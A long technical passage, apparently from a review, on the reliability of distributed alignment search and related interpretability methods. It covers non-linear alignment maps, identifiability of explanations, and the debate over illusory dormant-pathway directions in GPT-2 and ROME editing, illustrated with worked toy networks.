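None of these controls can confirm that a search found the right subspace, because nobody knows which subspace is right in a language model. Tanyel and Ayvaz mention benchmarks that avoid this problem by using networks compiled or trained to carry out a known algorithm. Compiling a network means translating a program directly into weights, which fixes where each variable is stored.

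Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network uses a known algorithm, since it can learn to give the right answers by an unexpected method. One can instead choose a subspace and train the network's weights until swapping the activations in that subspace has the effect the algorithm predicts. The loss is the same kind as in DAS, except that DAS fixes the weights and learns the subspace. If the loss reaches zero, the chosen subspace plays its intended role in the interventions, but it may not be the only subspace that would pass the test.

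A benchmark of this kind should report how close the learned subspace is to the true one as well as its IIA. The toy network from the founding DAS paper, which stores its first input at 20° from the first neuron's axis, illustrates the difference. Its output depends on the sum of its two neurons, which increases fastest along the direction at 45°. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), patching along a direction at angle θ raises the sum by

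√2 × cos(θ − 20°) × cos(θ − 45°)

The increase is 1.28 at the true angle of 20° and reaches its maximum of 1.35 at 32.5°, halfway between the two directions. Training with a loss that rewards a larger sum would therefore find a direction 12.5° away from the true one, with perfect IIA on this pair. Adding the source (1, 0) and rewarding the average increase over both pairs moves the best angle to about 19°. But training on the second pair alone would move it to 10°, so how close the learned direction is to the true one depends on the mix of pairs.

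A known algorithm also lets researchers check whether a test can single out the right explanation. The dead salmon paper describes a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. One common test keeps the parts in a proposed explanation and sets all others to 0. By that test, A alone, B alone and both together all explain the system perfectly. An interchange intervention rules out the explanation that only B matters. If the input is 0 and A receives the value it has when the input is 1, the output becomes 1.

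There is little direct evidence of this kind about DAS. The network whose weights Geiger and colleagues set by hand doesn't provide any, because they chose the location themselves instead of searching for it. The closest realistic case is the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues traced with other methods. Makelov and colleagues trained a DAS direction for the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8. They also calculated, without using DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Mover heads' attention from one name to the other. The cosine between the two directions was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition heads were the only heads whose contribution along the DAS direction depended on the order of the names.

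DAS had therefore found roughly the right direction, though a cosine of 0.78 still means an angle of 39°. In the same layer of the same model, it had also found a working direction in an MLP that apparently plays no important part in the task. Checking only the variable's known location would have missed the second result.

A useful benchmark for DAS would therefore include sites that receive the variable but don't use it, such as spare layers between the part that writes it and the part that reads it. Compiled networks may have few such layers, and they may give each variable its own direction, without the superposition found in language models, so DAS could do well on them and still give misleading results in a larger network.

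By testing both sites that use the variable and sites that don't, researchers could estimate how strongly a pass supports the claim that a site uses it. If DAS passed at 18 of 20 sites that use the variable and at 9 of 20 that don't, a pass would only double the odds that a site uses it. A control task or a random network cannot provide the first rate, because neither includes a site known to use the variable. How well the estimate applies to a language model depends on how closely the benchmark's sites that don't use the variable resemble such sites in the model.

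## How flexible the map may be before any network passes

A search can pass even in networks that don't use the hypothesised variable, and how often it does depends largely on which alignment maps it can choose from. DAS normally allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, with an IIA of 100%.

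### A wrong algorithm that passes

Suppose a network reads a number x from 0 to 3 and answers True if x is greater than 1. Its state has two neurons. The first holds x, and the second is always 0. The next layer answers True if the first neuron exceeds 1.5.

A researcher wrongly believes that the network first computes whether x is odd. In the hypothesised algorithm, a variable v is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, and the output is True if x − v is at least 2. It also solves the task, because x − v is 0, 0, 2 and 2 for the four inputs. But if the base input is 2 and v comes from an odd source input, x − v is 1, so the output changes to False.

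The researcher needs an alignment map with one coordinate for v and another for the rest. The map can turn each of the four states that the network produces, written (x, 0), into (v, x). Swapping v between an odd and an even number then gives a combination that no input produces, such as (1, 2). The map can send each of these combinations back to any unused state, so the researcher picks states in which the network gives the predicted answer.

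| Base x | v from the source | Predicted answer | State after the patch | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | False | (0, 1) | False |
| 1 | 0 | False | (1, 1) | False |
| 2 | 1 | False | (1, 2) | False |
| 3 | 0 | True | (3, 1) | True |

If base and source are both odd or both even, the patch changes nothing, as the algorithm predicts. IIA is therefore 100% over all 16 pairs, although the network never computes whether x is odd.

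A linear map can't do this. Patching one coordinate of a linear map changes the first neuron by c times the source minus the base, where c is fixed. With a base of 2, a source of 3 changes the neuron to 2 + c and a source of 1 changes it to 2 − c. The algorithm predicts False for both, which requires both values to be 1.5 or less, but they average 2. The best rotation gets 14 of the 16 pairs right, no more than a patch with no effect.

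### The theorem and its proof

The general proof uses the same trick. It requires five conditions:

- One could list all possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same state at any layer (input-injectivity), so the state retains all the information in the input.
- At every layer, there is a state that makes the network give each possible answer (output-surjectivity).
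- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies input-injectivity with probability one if its numbers have unlimited precision. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all their tokens.

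The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

1. Assign one coordinate of the new description to the hypothesised variable, and leave at least one other coordinate free.
2. For the states that inputs produce, choose the map so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. This is possible because one can list these states, while a coordinate can take any real value. The variable's coordinate then identifies the input, and so determines the variable's value.
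3. Swap the variable's coordinate with the source's. The result contains a code for the source and, in the free coordinate, a code for the base. Together they determine what the algorithm would answer.
4. Translate this combination back into an unused state in which the network gives that answer. At least one state gives it, and so do all states close enough to that one. There are more of these states than combinations, so the map never has to use one twice and remains invertible.
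5. Repeat this for the next layer, which still has all the information because it never merges two states.

The network contributes only a distinct code for each input and a set of states for each answer. The map contains the algorithm as an enormous lookup table. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent could find such a map from limited data.

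### What trained maps achieve

To see what gradient descent can find, they trained three kinds of map. The simplest keeps the neurons as they are and selects groups of them. The second is the rotation that DAS uses. The most flexible is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output. Adding layers makes this map more complex.

On the hierarchical equality task from the founding DAS paper, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network holds the two equalities. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

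For one rival algorithm, whose hypothesised variable was the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map, including the RevNet. Sutter and colleagues attribute this apparent contradiction of the theorem to the RevNet's limited capacity. With the usual 1.28 million training examples, the RevNet's IIA never exceeded 55%, even on those examples, but with a training set of only 1,000 it exceeded 99%. The information about the object's identity was probably available, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs shared a state.

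The indirect object identification (IOI) experiments used four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the first or the second name occurs again. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a RevNet as the map, IIA was 100% in all four models when their weights were still random. These random models don't meet the theorem's last condition. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. But a random sample of pairs will contain few such cases, and in the others the map can determine the patched state.

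The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly along with the model's own accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues also checked the maps on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task has three pairs of objects, and p, q and r stand for equality within the first, second and third pairs. The right answer is "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is equivalent to "q and (p or r)". One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r" as its intermediate variables, and the other computes "q" and "p or r". For each algorithm, the researchers trained the weights of a network to carry it out in chosen neurons, then searched both networks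 for both algorithms.

| Algorithm built into the network | IIA of that algorithm, rotation | IIA of the rival, rotation | With a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | about 100% | about 75% | Almost no difference |
| q and (p or r) | about 100% | about 65% | Both 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks, while RevNets did so in neither. This is good evidence for restricting the map, although the design favoured rotations because training had placed the variables in separate groups of neurons. The rival algorithm's scores could also mislead. A patch with no effect would have scored about 50%, so a researcher who tested only the rival and got 75% might have reported a partial success.

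### The dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other form, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing from a success. They also can't use the search for a map to find out whether networks store variables linearly, because its result depends on which maps they allow.

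How much this matters depends on how often networks store variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a vector encodes the symbol and its length encodes the position in the sequence. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no subspace contains only one of them. But Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

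Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage strong, and cite the finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, so a two-dimensional subspace can contain the whole variable, and DAS can swap it with an ordinary interchange intervention.

### Limiting the map's complexity

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but penalize complexity. In the largest Pythia model, a complex map fits at every stage of training, but a simple one fits only after the model has learned the task. Researchers could therefore report the simplest map that succeeds in the trained network and the simplest that succeeds in a random one. If the map for the random network has to be much more complex, training has probably made the variable easier to find. However, it isn't obvious how much complexity to allow, and researchers who use probes have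 debated the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity for years without settling it.

Restricting the search to linear maps may not be enough either. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, but a general linear map can read along a direction r and write along another direction w:

patched state = b + w(r·s − r·b), where r·w = 1

Suppose one neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and has no effect on the verb. Another neuron determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Patching along a direction at angle θ to the first neuron's axis, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, changes the second neuron by 2 sin θ cos θ, which is at most 1. If the map instead reads along r = (1, 0) and writes along w = (1, 10), the same swap changes the second neuron by 20. The linear map can therefore change the verb by amplifying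 a difference that otherwise has no effect on it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found maps of this kind in a real model, Pythia-1b. They invented a rule that "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". There is no reason to expect Pythia-1b to follow this rule. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, which allows only slightly more freedom than a rotation alone. The trained patches strongly changed the verb on held-out sentences, while pure rotations had a much weaker effect.

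The same kind of map also appeared to find the variable for carrying the one in Llama-3.1 8B, where ordinary DAS had shown only faint signs of success. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This small drop makes the apparent discovery much less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the model never uses these dimensions, because other components may have compensated.

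The 2026 paper also proves that a rotation can pass in this way under stricter conditions. Linear maps therefore vary in how easily they can force a pass. A report that describes the map only as linear omits whether it was a rotation and how many dimensions it swapped.

### Requiring the map to generalize

Testing on new data does not remove the problem, even though the lookup table in the proof works only for inputs it already contains. In the experiments with RevNets, all the IIAs except the training scores for the first object's identity came from held-out data. The maps had learned something that worked on new pairs, even in random networks.

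For the IOI task, this was partly because the test was too easy. The training and test sets shared names, though not sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, even complex maps failed in the random model, so their earlier success there had depended on the shared names. In the trained model, the RevNet still reached 100% and the rotation did reasonably well.

New objects did not have the same effect in the equality task. Its objects are random vectors, so nearly every test input contains only objects the map has never seen, yet the RevNet still exceeded 80% in the random network. The RevNet is itself a neural network and probably learned a general rule for comparing objects, which works on new objects whether the network under study or the map carries it out. Generalization can therefore rule out a memorised table, but not a map that has learned to compute the variable.

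### Making linearity part of the hypothesis

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an account of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement an algorithm. They translate the system's variables into new ones with an invertible function, then group the new variables so that each group corresponds to a variable in the algorithm. The system implements the algorithm if the translated system and the algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions. The account makes the choice of maps explicit, because implementation is always relative to a class C of permitted translations, such as all rotations or all invertible functions.

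For example, a circuit with two internal nodes can decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. D1 records whether the objects in the first pair are equal, and D2 already contains the final answer, which the output copies. No node records whether the objects in the second pair are equal, but checking whether D1 and D2 agree recovers this. An invertible function can therefore translate the circuit into one that compares each pair separately.

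The translation makes the interventions much less natural. Setting only the first pair's variable to "equal" in the translated circuit requires fixing D1 and replacing the function that computes D2 with one that depends only on the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open whether the original circuit should count as implementing the algorithm. They suggest the answer depends on what we want from a computational explanation, particularly on which states we are willing to call representations.

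Under the criteria they adopt, a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. In the example with odd numbers, the network's state carries information about whether x is odd, because it contains x, but the network doesn't use that information. An unrestricted map can hide the difference between carrying information and using it, because the map itself can use the information.

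Misrepresentation creates a further problem for choosing an algorithm by highest IIA alone. Suppose a network treats two unequal objects as equal, and so gives a wrong answer. An algorithm with this exception built in fits the network perfectly, while one that compares objects correctly fits slightly less well. We might still prefer the correct algorithm as an explanation because it is simpler and lets us describe the wrong answer as a mistake.

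Applied to DAS, this account suggests stating the class of maps in the claim. A researcher would claim that a network stores a variable in a subspace of a certain size at a certain site, rather than just that the network computes the variable. A failed search then counts only against that narrower claim. Researchers also have an independent reason to take linear storage seriously, because later layers begin by multiplying the state by a matrix and can easily read a variable stored along a direction. Stating the class seems the most defensible of the three replies, as long as researchers choose it before they see the scores. If they switch to a more flexible map only after a rotation has failed, as one might with the carry variable, a success is much weaker evidence.

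### When several explanations pass

Even with a fixed class of maps, more than one explanation may pass the test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if, given its assumptions, the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standard. They call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

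Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to examine every candidate. One of these networks computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". They tried only two algorithms and found 159 different mappings onto groups of neurons that had perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

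They also worked in the opposite direction. They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, then interpreted each neuron as a logical operation. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, but adding operations beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

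It is hard to say what this implies for language models. They are far larger than these networks, which should allow more explanations, but they also perform many more tasks. XOR has only four inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source if we ignore the noise the researchers added. A language task offers many more pairs, and some may rule out rival explanations. But Méloux and colleagues searched only groups of neurons, while DAS also searches all the directions that combine neurons, so it has more candidates.

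Other researchers have noted the same gap more generally. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that the map between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where the network represents each variable.

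Some cases of non-uniqueness are compatible with constitutive relevance. If the same variable passes in two places, the network may hold two copies, and both may be parts of the mechanism, like a person's two kidneys. Two different algorithms passing is more troubling, because they imply different accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer. This matters to someone who claims to have found the mechanism, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

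### Why one high IIA does not exclude a rival

Scientists usually decide between two theories by finding a case where their predictions differ. Such a case is easy to find in the example with the numbers from 0 to 3. The right algorithm has one variable, whether x exceeds 1. With base 2 and source 3, swapping this variable leaves the answer True, while the algorithm with odd numbers predicts False. Yet both have an IIA of 100%.

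Both algorithms can pass because each has its own alignment map, so the two tests change the network's state in different ways and their predictions never conflict. For example, the right algorithm's patch sets the first neuron to 3, while the wrong algorithm's patch sets it to 1. If both algorithms are certain to pass, observing a pass for one doesn't change the odds between them. Only a restriction on the maps can force one of them to fail, as the wrong algorithm did when the map had to be linear.

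A researcher should therefore run the same search for plausible rivals that are about as easy to fit as the favoured hypothesis. In the founding DAS paper, one rival was a variable for the first object's identity. Its failure is weaker evidence than it seemed, because it failed even with a RevNet that could fit the equality variables in a random network. A variable that identifies an object has far more possible values than a true-or-false variable, so it can fail because it is harder to fit. The two algorithms for the task with three pairs make a fairer comparison, since each has two true-or-false variables.

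## Whether the patch opens a pathway the network does not use

A rotation that swaps a few dimensions has far less freedom than a non-linear map, but it can still succeed for the wrong reason, by sending the source's information along a route that carries nothing when the network runs without intervention. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed how patching along a single direction can do this and called the result an interpretability illusion. Several of DAS's developers replied that the result was an ordinary fact about distributed representations.

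### A direction made from two unrelated neurons

The simplest example is a toy network that takes a number x, computes three hidden neurons and outputs x unchanged:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2 h2 + h3

The neuron h3 carries x to the output. The neuron h1 also holds x, but its output weight is 0, so it is a causally disconnected direction, meaning that changes along it do not affect the output. The neuron h2 is a dormant direction. Its output weight is 2, so changing it would change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

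Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The base state is then (1, 0, 1) and the source state (5, 0, 5).

| Direction patched | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 and h2 in equal parts, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h1 or h2 alone does not change the output, but patching the direction halfway between them works as well as patching h3. The projections of the two states on this direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch moves the base state by 4/√2 along it, adding 2 to both h1 and h2. Only the change in h2 affects the output, adding 4 to it. h3, which normally carries the input, still holds the base's value of 1.

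The patch works because it uses the same direction to measure the difference in h1, where the two inputs differ, and to write part of that difference into h2, where it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of h1 and h2 maximizes this effect. If the direction lies at an angle α to h1, the dormant neuron h2 receives cos α sin α times the difference in h1, and this factor peaks at one half when α is 45°. The exact match with the source's output depends on the weight of 2. With a smaller weight, no mixture of h1 and h2 could move the output all the way to 5.

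### Both halves of mutual manipulability

Changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the value along the mixed direction from 0.7 to 3.5. When an experimenter changes that value from 0.7 to 3.5, the output rises from 1 to 5. The direction therefore meets both halves of mutual manipulability, the top-down half through h1 and the bottom-up half through h2. Neither neuron alone meets both. The direction also satisfies the matching condition of Craver, Glennan and Povich, because the patch writes a value that occurs along the direction for a real input.

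Causal betweenness seems to exclude the mixed direction. The input affects h1, but h1 does not affect the output, and h2 affects the output, but the input does not affect h2, so no influence travels from input to output through either neuron. However, this argument assumes that the neurons are the variables through which influences travel. If the mixed direction is a variable, the remaining routes are the directions at right angles to it. The patch holds all of these at their base values, as Baumgartner and Casini's stricter experiment requires, and the output still changes.

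Makelov and colleagues point out the problem themselves. They describe the same hidden layer with three new coordinates, the first of which is the mixed direction:

d1 = (1, 1, 0)/√2

d2 = (−1, 1, −2)/√6

d3 = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

| Coordinate | Value on input x | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.71x | 1.41 | Carries x to the output |
| d2 | −1.22x | 0 | Causally disconnected |
| d3 | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

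This rotation changes neither the outputs nor the effect of any patch, but the mixed direction now carries the input. The neuron h3 equals −0.82 d2 + 0.58 d3, so it is now a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Anyone who rejects the mixed direction for being such a mixture would have to reject h3 in the new description.

There are also other candidates besides these two directions. A patch along any unit-length direction (a, b, c) gives the source's output for every pair of inputs if (a + c)(2b + c) = 1, and a curve of directions meets this condition. Causal betweenness can select one of them only after someone has decided which variables the network consists of, and in a linear toy network the computation gives no reason to choose the neurons as those variables.

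A transformer's separate components provide more guidance. Reversing the roles in the same way in GPT-2 would require a rotation that mixes the neurons of an MLP layer with the residual stream that bypasses it. Makelov and colleagues argue that such mixtures make poor units of explanation, since attention heads and MLP layers appear to perform different functions. Their case against illusory directions therefore depends on a view about the network's parts that the experiments on the direction don't establish.

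### The direction in GPT-2's MLP

DAS found the disputed direction for the IOI task in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP lies between the S-Inhibition heads that write the position signal and the Name Mover heads that read it.

An MLP's hidden state can affect the rest of the network only through the down-projection, which maps its 3,072 dimensions to 768. The down-projection therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the hidden state within that space have no effect on anything later. The directions orthogonal to the null space form the row space. Any learned direction is the sum of a null-space part, which is causally disconnected, and a row-space part, which can affect the output.

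Makelov and colleagues use this split to test the patch by patching along the row part alone. If the learned direction represents something the MLP passes on, removing the null part should make little difference, because the MLP's output does not depend on it. If the effect mostly disappears, the patch depended on differences in the null part. They also compare how far the inputs spread out along the two parts, since the inputs should hardly vary along the row part if it is dormant.

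They ran an approximate version of the same test on a direction that DAS had learned in the residual stream after layer 8. Every direction there can affect some later component, so they treated the 192 dimensions that three Name Mover heads use for their queries as the row space. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, and how often the model then output the repeated name.

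| What the experimenter patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

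The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its null part is removed. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the model's prediction of the right name. The residual stream direction keeps about nine tenths of its effect without its null part. About 91% of its length lies in the dimensions that the Name Mover heads read, compared with about half for a random direction.

Other measurements fit the explanation from the toy network. The null and row parts of the MLP direction have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the predicted equal mixture, and the null part separates the two orders of the names much better than the row part does. The MLP normally writes little about the order of the names along the direction that most affects the Name Mover heads' attention, but the patch makes it write a strong signal there, with the opposite sign.

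All these results come from test sentences that the search had not seen, so overfitting doesn't explain them. Makelov and colleagues also considered whether the MLP might store the order of the names in more than one dimension. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace reduced the logit difference by 62%. The effect fell to 17% when they split each of the 100 directions into a null part and a row part and patched all 200 parts, giving each its own source value. In the residual stream, the same procedure changed the effect only from 190% to 200%.

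Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between a component that writes a variable and another that reads it. The search needs a direction that can write the right signal and a direction along which the inputs differ. The first almost certainly exists because the down-projection can produce any vector in the residual stream. The hidden state provides the second because the MLP's nonlinearity largely preserves the differences between its inputs. When they compared these differences before the nonlinearity with those in the null space after it, a linear fit explained roughly 80% or more of the variation in every layer except the first. Neither direction's existence depends on what the MLP has learned, which is why a random MLP worked too.

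Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream. Every earlier component's contribution at the patched token passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch there, as it can when the patch is in the MLP. This removes one cause of illusions, but the patched state may still activate a dormant pathway in a later layer.

### Patching a fact and editing one

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They used 40 pairs of facts the model knew, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained one direction in an MLP's hidden state at the last token of the subject to change the answer when patched from one prompt into the other. Many patches succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the row part. Patching the whole hidden state hardly changed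 the relative scores of the two answers.

This bears on a method for changing what a model "knows". ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces a fact by making a small permanent change to one MLP's down-projection W. The new matrix is W + pqᵀ, where p and q are vectors. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, because everything it adds to the output points in the single direction p. For a hidden state h, the edit and a patch along v add these vectors to the MLP's output:

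edit: (q·h) p

patch: (v·h_s − v·h_b) Wv

The patch and the edit both add a multiple of one fixed vector. So if p is the vector that the patch adds, and q is any vector for which q·h_b = 1, the edit makes exactly the same change at the patched token. Unlike the patch, the edit also affects every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

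The link also holds approximately in reverse. They replaced ROME edits with interventions on single directions, which could have any length, and set the value along each direction to zero instead of taking it from a source. In layers 20 to 35, the edits and the interventions had very similar effects. Without the null part, the interventions achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

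Peter Hase and colleagues had earlier found that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A dormant pathway explains how this can happen. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, since an edit is supposed to alter the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The reply and the test's arithmetic

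*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* begins with the toy network, where h3, the direction that both sides consider faithful, also fails the null-space test. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row space is spanned by (0, 2, 1)/√5. The component of h3 in the row space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this component changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

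The same calculation for the mixed direction gives 2.6, or 40%. By this version of the test, the faithful direction looks worse than the illusory one. But the result depends on whether the experimenter rescales the row part to length one before patching:

| Direction | Change in output | Row part at its own length | Row part rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 4 | 0.8 (20%) | 4 (100%) |
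| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 4 | 1.6 (40%) | 4 (100%) |

A patch uses the direction both to measure the difference and to write it, so shortening the direction scales the effect by the square of its length. The row part of h3 has a length of 0.45, and 0.45² is about 0.2. The row part of the mixed direction has a length of 0.63, and 0.63² is about 0.4. After rescaling, both row parts become the same direction, so they have the same effect.

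The reply notes in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the parts, and says this would make h3 look even more illusory. The arithmetic shows that h3 instead passes the test completely when the parts are rescaled. The illusory direction also passes, however, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two in the toy network, where both fail without rescaling. Comparing the spread of the inputs doesn't help either. The inputs spread twice as far along the null part as along the row part for h3, but only 1.2 times as far for the mixed direction, so h3 again looks more suspicious.

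The objection is weaker against the GPT-2 results. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace that each part spans, which amounts to rescaling that part. In this version of the test, the MLP direction kept only 29% of its effect (13.5 out of 46.7), while both toy directions would have kept all of theirs.

The difference arises because the toy example treats all three neurons as one component. The row space then includes the signal that h3 carries, so the row space cannot be dormant in a working network. In GPT-2, the main signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, and the test covers only the MLP. We can reproduce this in the toy network by treating h1 and h2 as the MLP and h3 as the residual stream. Within this small MLP, h1 is the null space and h2 is the row space. The row part of the mixed direction now lies along h2, and patching that part has no effect, whatever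 its length. Patching h1 and h2 together also leaves the output at 1. h3 has no null part and keeps its full effect. The test therefore separates the two directions, provided that the boundary between the components is meaningful.

A comparison with whole-state patching can also help or not depending on this boundary. Tanyel and Ayvaz check whether patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state. If the whole state includes h3, patching the mixed direction has no larger effect, because both patches give 5. Patching the direction in GPT-2's MLP does have a larger effect, 46.7% against −8% for the whole state.

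### Two cancelling copies

The reply also offers a different interpretation. If we rotate only h1 and h2, so that one new coordinate is their sum and the other their difference, the network computes

output = x − x + x

The first two terms come from the new coordinates and the last from h3. Patching the first x or the last from 1 to 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 or 1 − 1 + 5, so both patches succeed. On this view, the network copies its input in two ways, and an interpretability method should be able to find both. The reply agrees that such directions are common in MLP layers. Inputs usually differ partly along directions that later layers ignore, and according to the reply, there is no reason for a faithful representation to avoid them.

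Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-2 MLP could contain two cancelling signals, but consider this unlikely. They argue that strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and that it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating heads contained such a pair. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the sum and difference of any disconnected direction and any dormant direction form a cancelling pair. Such pairs are therefore common, even in a random MLP, so finding one reveals little about what the network has learned.

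The two descriptions have different consequences for constitutive relevance. Under the first, the MLP plays no part in moving the name order from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Mover heads. Under the second, it contains two signals whose contributions nearly cancel. Researchers cannot decide between the descriptions by patching one of the signals, because the result would be the same under both. A researcher who prefers the second would need other evidence, such as a case where the network changes one signal without the other.

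### Whether DAS had found anything to explain

The reply also questions whether the GPT-2 experiments found anything. Patching the direction in the MLP flipped 4.2% of answers, in a model that solves the task about 92% of the time. It treats this as a failed search, and compares it with the IIA of about 85% that some of the same researchers had obtained with Alpaca. It adds that a percentage decrease in logit difference can look large even when the probabilities barely change. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of one of two names from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves.

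That example differs greatly from the IOI case, where the average logit difference on the test sentences was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% reduction lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a considerable effect for one component but rarely changes the answer.

Makelov and colleagues argue that a low rate of flipped answers is normal for a single component, because four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it. The reply's own experiments support this. DAS directions trained separately on each attention head in layer 8 all had an IIA of 0%, including those on heads 6 and 10, which are S-Inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to write the signal. Even together, heads 6 and 10 reached less than 20%. A component can therefore have an IIA near zero and still contribute to the task.

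A researcher who relied on IIA would still have avoided the illusion here. In the reply's replication, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had an IIA of 70%, and the best direction in the MLP had 4%. IIA rose from 11% in the state entering layer 8 to 69% in the state leaving it, and reached 48% in the output of the layer's attention heads. These results agree with Wang and colleagues' circuit. Both sides therefore locate the position signal in the same place, but disagree about how to describe a weaker effect elsewhere.

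The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This can only test whether the patched model returns the source's answer. A direction in the hidden state of GPT-2 XL has thousands of free parameters, and one pair barely constrains them. The reply predicts that such directions would not work for other facts. The experiment still shows that a single direction can force a new answer through an MLP even when the MLP's ordinary output does not, which is enough for the link with ROME. But it provides no evidence that DAS would produce an illusion of factual recall when trained on many facts and tested on others.

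### States the network never produces

The row part of the MLP direction is dormant because the network's activations hardly vary along it without intervention. A patch that activates it therefore produces an unusual state. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when such departures from natural states matter.

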